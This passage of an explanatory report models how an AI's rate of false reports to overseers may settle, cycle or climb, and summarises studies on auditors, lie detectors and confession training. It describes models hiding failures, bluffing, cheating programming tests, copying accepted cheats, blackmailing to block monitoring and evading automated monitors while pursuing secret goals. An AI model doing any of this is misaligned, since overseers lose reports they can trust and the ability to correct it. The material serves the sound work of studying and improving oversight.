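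## Whether the rate of false reports settles, swings or climbs

A single measurement of the misreporting rate can't show whether the rate is steady, cycling or rising. An overseer who tolerates a few false reports needs to know which, because a rate that is acceptable now may later rise too high. Models of evolution and learning mainly help distinguish a steady rate from a cycle, while experiments that train language models provide more evidence on whether it rises.

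### Cycles around the stable mix

The begging simulations used the replicator dynamics, which a single equation describes. If *x* is the share of a population that follows a rule, *u* is the payoff from that rule and *ū* is the population's average payoff, then

d*x*/d*t* = *x*(*u* − *ū*).

When Kane and Zollman applied this equation to the begging game, populations near the hybrid equilibrium lost the rules that play no part in it. A population of children and parents who use only the remaining rules circles the equilibrium in a closed orbit, returning to where it started instead of settling. Populations changed so slowly in this region that Kane and Zollman ran these simulations for 50,000 generations, compared with 10,000 for honest signalling.

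The reporting game behaves in the same way when the share of failures that the AI hides and the share of favourable reports that the overseer checks both follow the replicator equation, with the earlier values. The table shows one possible cycle, in which both sides adjust at the same speed. Payoffs are per failure for the AI and per task for the overseer.

| Point in the cycle | Share of failures hidden | Audit rate |
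|---|---|---|
| Misreports peak | 50% | 20% and rising |
| Checks peak | 18% and falling | 52% |
| Misreports reach their lowest point | 3% | 20% and falling |
| Checks reach their lowest point | 18% and rising | 3% |

Averaged over a full cycle, the AI hides 18% of its failures and the audit rate is 20%. Both figures, and the overseer's average loss, are the same as in the stable mix, so long-run averages can't distinguish a cycle from a steady rate. A single measurement can also mislead. The audit rate is 20% both when misreports are most common and when they are rarest, but the share of favourable reports that are false is 5.3% at the peak and only 0.3% at the lowest point.

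The swings stay the same size only if both sides adjust continuously. If each side reacts once a month to the other's most recent behaviour, both overshoot and the swings grow.

Chance can also disturb the cycle. In *Exploring the importance of stochasticity to hybrid equilibria*, Chisausky, Zollman and Ruxton (2025) simulated individual signallers and receivers, including the random events that the replicator equation leaves out. Populations moved towards hybrid equilibria where these existed, but then oscillated around the predicted values, often drastically. A fixed rate of honest error would give no reason to expect such oscillations, and Chisausky and colleagues suggest that biologists might use them to detect hybrid equilibria in nature.

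An AI's rate of false reports might not swing so freely, because its weights change only when a developer retrains it. Between updates, an overseer could audit less for months without changing how often the AI misreports, unless the AI learned of the lower audit rate and responded to it during its work.

### Why some simulations never reach a mix

Partly honest signalling doesn't always emerge when two parties learn from experience. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) had two reinforcement learning agents play the Sir Philip Sidney game repeatedly, starting without a fixed list of strategies. The agents mostly learned to do without signals. The donor gave the resource anyway, or kept it if giving was not worthwhile.

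This is weaker evidence against the stable mix than it seems. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi show results for a recipient that always needs the resource and for one that never does. The donor could learn nothing new from a signal in either case, so the agents had no reason to develop one. They argue that the probability of need doesn't affect the outcome, but a mix of honest and false signals depends on the donor being unsure whether the recipient is in need. The results do show that two learners can reach an outcome in which one side gives without asking for information. An overseer who always accepts an AI's work would be in a similar position.

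False signalling can also be temporary. In *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks*, Scott, Kiers and West (2025) model plants that could warn their neighbours about an insect attack. A false alarm can benefit a plant by making its competitors waste resources on defence, but neighbours then evolve to ignore alarms, which removes the benefit.

False warnings can't persist in this model because plants gain nothing by sending true ones either, since those would help the same competitors. Scott and colleagues note that false signals can be stable elsewhere if they are rare enough for receivers to benefit from responding. Fork-tailed drongos, for example, warn meerkats about real predators but sometimes give a false alarm and steal the food that the fleeing meerkats leave behind. This suggests that overseers will tolerate some false AI reports only if they also get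 enough useful true ones. If they don't, the likely result is that they stop relying on reports, rather than that misreports climb indefinitely.

### Training a solver and an auditor together

Agarwal and colleagues designed a game for language models in which both sides learn. A solver can behave well or badly, and an auditor can check its answer or let it pass. The solver gains *w* by behaving badly but loses *D* if the auditor checks. The auditor gains *c* for catching bad behaviour, loses *m* for each check and loses a further *e* if the answer it checked was good. In the mixed equilibrium, the solver behaves well with probability (*c* − *m*)/(*c* + *e*), and the auditor checks with probability *w*/*D*.

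With *w* = 1, *D* = 5, *c* = 50, *m* = 1 and *e* = 0, the solver behaves badly 2% of the time and the auditor checks 20% of answers, the same rates as in the reporting game. If the auditor loses 10 whenever it checks a good answer, the solver behaves badly about 18% of the time. Penalising an automated auditor for false alarms may therefore increase misconduct by the model it audits.

Agarwal and colleagues point out that this equilibrium is not, in general, a stable attractor, a state the two models return to after a disturbance. The solver's incentive depends only on how often the auditor checks, and the auditor's only on how often the solver behaves badly. If the solver starts behaving badly too often, it has no incentive to stop until the auditor checks more. By the time the solver responds, the auditor is checking too often, so the two models circle the equilibrium instead of approaching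 it.

Their remedy is to keep changing the rewards. After each round of training, a controller measures how the two models behave on fresh problems and chooses one of eight reward schemes for the next round. It favours schemes that have worked well but continues to try those whose effects are still uncertain. The aim is to keep the models near a state in which the solver behaves well and the auditor rarely needs to check. That state isn't an equilibrium, because an unchecked solver would eventually exploit the lack of checks. But the models adjust gradually, so the controller can change the rewards before that happens.

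Agarwal and colleagues tested this on programming problems with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test to expose a bug. They define a hallucination as an incorrect program that the solver submitted.

| Training method | Hallucinations at the end of training |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, detailed scheme | 59.8% |
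| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 60.8% |
| Solver trained without an auditor | 62.2% |

The rate started at 61.9% and stayed close to that level with fixed rewards. Only the changing rewards made much difference, cutting hallucinations by 52% compared with the best alternative.

The result comes from one training run for each method. On a separate set of problems, the solver trained with changing rewards submitted wrong programs 56.75% of the time, compared with 84% for the solver trained with the simpler fixed scheme. However, it declined to answer much more often and solved fewer problems. A wrong program may also be an honest mistake rather than a misreport. The experiment shows that a developer can steer two learning models away from a bad outcome, but not that misreports would settle at any particular rate.

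### Training with an imperfect lie detector

If a developer penalises the misreports it catches, the model may become honest or may learn to produce misreports that escape detection. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, studied which happens, using a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Answers that the detector flags go to a careful evaluator who usually prefers the truth, and the rest go to a cheaper one who usually prefers a plausible lie. The evaluators' preferences then become the reward for further training.

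With detectors that caught at least 90% of lies, models of every size became substantially less deceptive. With weaker detectors, more deception went undetected. When the detector was strong, larger models deceived undetected less often. With one that caught 99% of lies, undetected deception made up 34% of answers from a model with 1 billion parameters and 14% from one with 405 billion.

Based on a simple average of the evaluators' choices, we would expect honesty at much lower detection rates. The cheap evaluator in this experiment chose an undetected lie over the truth about 73% of the time, and the careful one chose a detected lie about 12% of the time. Evaluators therefore preferred the truth on average once the detector caught more than about 38% of lies. Stronger detection probably still mattered because training can favour the kinds of lie that a detector misses. In most comparisons,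 how deceptive the models were before reinforcement learning mattered about as much as the strength of detection.

The reporting game assumes that every misreport is equally likely to escape a check, so it leaves out this possibility. If training selects for misreports that escape, checks will catch a smaller share of them over time, and a larger share of reports will have to be audited to deter misreporting. An overseer could see fewer misreports even as the true rate rose.

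Detectors can also wrongly flag true reports. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the detector on text unlike the model's own answers, it sometimes flagged more than half of the truthful answers. The careful evaluator then uses up time checking true reports.

### Training that tips towards honesty or bluffing

According to the training argument for escalation, a model facing fixed checks would move towards hiding either all of its failures or none. The closest test is *Honesty Is a Race*, in which Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained small language models to judge whether a program is correct. The verdict "correct" always earned a reward of *b*, because the checker could not confirm it. The verdict "buggy" earned *r* only if the model also supplied an input that made the program fail.

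Calling a buggy program "correct" is a bluff, which earns the model a reward of *b*. An honest attempt proposes an input and earns *r* if the input works. If a share *p* of the model's proposed inputs work, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average, so training should favour honesty if *pr* is greater than *b*. One of the code models began with *p* = 0.735. If a working input earns 1, honesty should survive in this signalling model only if "correct" earns less than 0.735.

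Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven settings that covered logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. They counted a run as collapsed if it ended with honesty at or below 20%. No run above the threshold collapsed, but most runs well below it did. On one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier could still recover the right answer from a collapsed model's internal activity, which suggests that the model was misreporting the answer and had not merely failed to work it out.

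Early training was often a poor guide to these outcomes. Runs just above the threshold first moved towards bluffing, almost completely in the case of code, and later recovered. Four runs at 95% of the threshold also lost most of their honesty, then recovered to between 68% and 85%, because training made the models better at finding proof before bluffing took over. In four comparison runs, the reward for an honest attempt was random instead of depending on the quality of the proof, and all four collapsed. A developer who looked only at early training could therefore mistake a temporary dip in honesty for escalation, or stop a run that was about to recover.

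They also found that a smaller reward could sustain honesty if training began with a larger one. One model trained at 92% of the threshold from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honesty, and was at most 47% honest by the end. When they first trained it with generous rewards for valid proof and then cut the reward, it stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. But more reward is not always better, since at three times the threshold, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy.

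These runs mostly support tipping rather than a stable mix. However, the checker's rules stayed the same, so checking didn't get stricter when bluffs became common.

### Drift when training ignores reports

Admissions of failure can also change when training neither rewards nor punishes them. For *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles. The model could already admit failure before this training, and the training rewarded only correct solutions.

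The 20 versions had similar ability, solving 34–49% of the puzzles, but they admitted between 25.7% and 90.3% of their failures. Ten admitted more failures than the starting model and ten admitted fewer, so there was no common trend. The versions falsely claimed success in 9–28% of failures, and in a larger model the range was 2–59%. For the other failures they didn't admit, the models said nothing.

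Tiny differences were enough to produce this spread. Feng and colleagues continued training ten times from one saved state, changing only the random choices in the model's later answers. The share of failures the model admitted ranged from 11% to 88%, the widest range in eight such tests. Its use of a neutral phrase, "Thanks for the question", varied just as widely when training gave it no clear rule for using the phrase, so the variation need not come from a motive to deceive.

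Penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour on failed answers made the results more consistent. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty also reduced the share of failures falsely reported as successes from 27% to 14%. The smaller model, however, solved fewer puzzles under the penalty.

### Whether rewarded cheating spreads

Tolerating a minor misreport would be more dangerous if rewarding it also encouraged worse conduct. Researchers have tested a similar concern by rewarding models that cheated on programming tests, for example by writing code that recognises a test and returns the expected answer. Such code has the same effect on an automated check as a false claim that the program works, although it isn't a written report.

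Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. The model received hints about ways to cheat, and in the runs where it learned to cheat, it soon did so nearly every time. They measured misconduct in unrelated situations, including whether the model would use blackmail to block a monitoring system or fabricate evidence against a colleague. Misconduct rose as the model learned to cheat, with no comparable rise in the runs where it never learned.

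Removing the opportunities to cheat stopped the spread and kept misconduct low. So did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, even though it still learned to cheat. This second method, called inoculation prompting, may work because the model no longer learns to associate cheating with being badly behaved.

Training the model beforehand on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described cheating as compatible with good behaviour made it more misaligned, although it appeared to accept the idea. It scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misconduct scale from 0 to 1 after training on the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without them. The evidence for inoculation prompting is also mixed. Jose and Stastny cite a separate replication that found no measurable benefit, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide misconduct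 behind triggers in the context.

Cheating spread much less in a different model. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded gpt-oss-20b for cheating in programming environments. Its rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38% on one set of new programming tasks, but only slightly on two other tests. They had first trained some versions of the model to follow written principles that included honesty and a ban on cheating. These versions still learned to cheat on programming tasks, even when training continued to reward the principles. But they cheated less than the original on tasks unlike those in training, so the training in principles had some lasting effect.

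In a second experiment from the same study, closer to misreporting, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded models for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems, then tested whether they lied about facts. The models trained on principles lied barely more than the original model. Rewarding one kind of misconduct can therefore affect honesty elsewhere, but earlier training can limit the effect.

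Telling a model not to cheat helps only partly if training rewards cheating. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced cheating in four models but did not prevent it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found that two models began cheating when their genuine performance stopped improving, and two others began when theirs fell. That timing fits the idea that models start faking success when honest work no longer increases their reward.

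### Copying without training

Cheating can also spread between agents whose weights never change. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent worked on a programming problem with one faulty test, which it could pass only by breaking a rule in its instructions. It could instead submit honest code that failed the test, or report the fault.

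When agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of earlier submissions. Among those that saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

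Vaid also varied how the record described the same cheat, which gives the most direct evidence that tolerance itself matters. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents who saw the cheats still cheated. A rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, even though it no longer signals approval.

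Vaid then tracked cheating in 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, with no record of acceptance. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

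Habits carried over more strongly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% cheated on the next, even with an empty record, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39%. An overseer may therefore be able to interrupt this escalation by starting a new session and keeping rejected work out of the shared record.

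### Training models to confess

A developer can try to make a model admit its misreports when asked. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations. The model answered a school-level question correctly in half of them and falsely in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly.

Li and colleagues then gave the model longer tasks with a secret goal to conceal. In one task, it had to plan a trip for a group while secretly sharing the user's location with an outsider. Before the confession training, the model always denied having a secret goal. Afterwards, it nearly always admitted having one, and it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time. Its score for distinguishing between having a secret goal and not having one rose from 0 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Follow-up questions recovered between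 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task.

After confession training, the model pursued its secret goals as successfully as before and evaded an automated monitor just as often. In the reporting game, the training gives the overseer an easy check that detects most misreports, but it does not make the model averse to the first misreport. If asking a question lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.05 instead of 1 and exposes 95% of misreports, the share of false reports in the stable mix is about 0.1% instead of 2%.

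That calculation assumes that the model keeps confessing after developers start to act on its confessions. If further training penalises each admitted misreport, denial becomes more rewarding and the check may stop working. Li and colleagues did not test this. The secret goals in their experiments also came from instructions in the prompt, and the model admitted to those instructions whether or not it had carried them out. A model might be less able to describe a habit it acquired in training.

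Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, use a small add-on to make a model describe hidden behaviours it has learned. The add-on detected the hidden behaviour in all seven cases where training had implanted one. Timing may matter for any method that rewards admissions, because Feng and colleagues found that rewards can make a model report failures more often while it still reports some, but not once those reports have disappeared from its answers.

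### Following a deployed model

These experiments cover simulated animals, models during training or agents over a few rounds of a task, so none tracks a deployed model's misreporting over time. To tell whether the rate settles, swings or climbs in deployment, an overseer would have to record misreports and checks together.

| Outcome | Share of failures misreported | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Steady average | Roughly constant | Roughly constant |
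| Swings | Rises and falls | Rises and falls, with a delay |
| Rising trend | Keeps rising | Constant or falling |

The overseer would need a separate random sample of reports that it checks at the same rate every month. Otherwise, it would find fewer misreports whenever it checked less and could mistake this for an improvement. The checks would also have to stay equally good at detecting misreports. In the cycle described earlier, a monthly sample of 200 favourable reports would contain about 11 misreports at the peak and usually one or none at the lowest point. If the sample led to penalties, it would also act as a minimum audit rate and might suppress the swings it was meant to measure.

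Model updates make the comparison harder. Two retrainings of Feng and colleagues' small model with the same recipe typically differed by about 20 percentage points in the share of failures they reported. A shift of that size after an update could therefore be due to chance in training, without any change in the overseer or the incentives.
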